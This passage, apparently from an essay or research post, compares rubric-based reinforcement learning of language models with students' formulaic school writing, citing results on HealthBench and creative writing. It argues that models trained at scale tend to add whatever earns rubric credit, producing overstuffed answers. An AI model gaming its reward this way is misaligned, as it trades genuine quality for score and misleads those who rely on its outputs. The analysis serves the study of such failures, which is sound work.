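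The other rows are more informative. RuscaRL beat training on scores in only one of the six comparisons, by a single point, and four of the others were within about five points. Showing a model the rubric clearly helps with HealthBench, where the physicians' criteria are mostly things to include, but it does little for fiction. The copy-matching approach may even make fiction worse. A version of it in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's creative-writing score from 36.0 to 23.2, although that version had a smaller limit on how much text it generated in training. A short story is a highly holistic target, and Bhattarai and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about rubric rewards, call them the wrong tool when the target is "genuinely holistic".

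### Which way the differences cut

The argument for expecting models to become more formulaic than students rests on scale and motive. Students drift toward formulas even though they write few essays, get bored and care a little about what they are saying. A model doesn't get bored or care, it can make a million attempts, and its judge scores each answer separately, so every weakness in the scoring should matter more. Hiding the rubric from the model is little protection, because over that many attempts it can still learn what raises the score.

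Models may write less formulaically than students because rubric training lacks some of the causes of formulaic school writing. Much of that writing comes from a template that a teacher or website recommends to people who are short of time, knowledge and confidence. Rubric training supplies no template. Its criteria change with every prompt, about half their weight can be on particular facts, and a developer who dislikes the result can edit them the same day. A school rubric that requires "at least five paragraphs" causes five-paragraph essays much more directly than anything in most training sets does.

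The argument from scale is strong for content, and the argument from missing causes is strong for layout. A policy should be more inclined than a student to add whatever tends to earn credit, and to keep adding it. But without a shared rubric or a coach, a fixed structure has to come from criteria that recur across prompts or from the examples the model imitated earlier. The experience of schools is therefore a fairly good reason to expect overstuffed answers from rubric training, and a weaker reason to expect the same five-paragraph structure every time.
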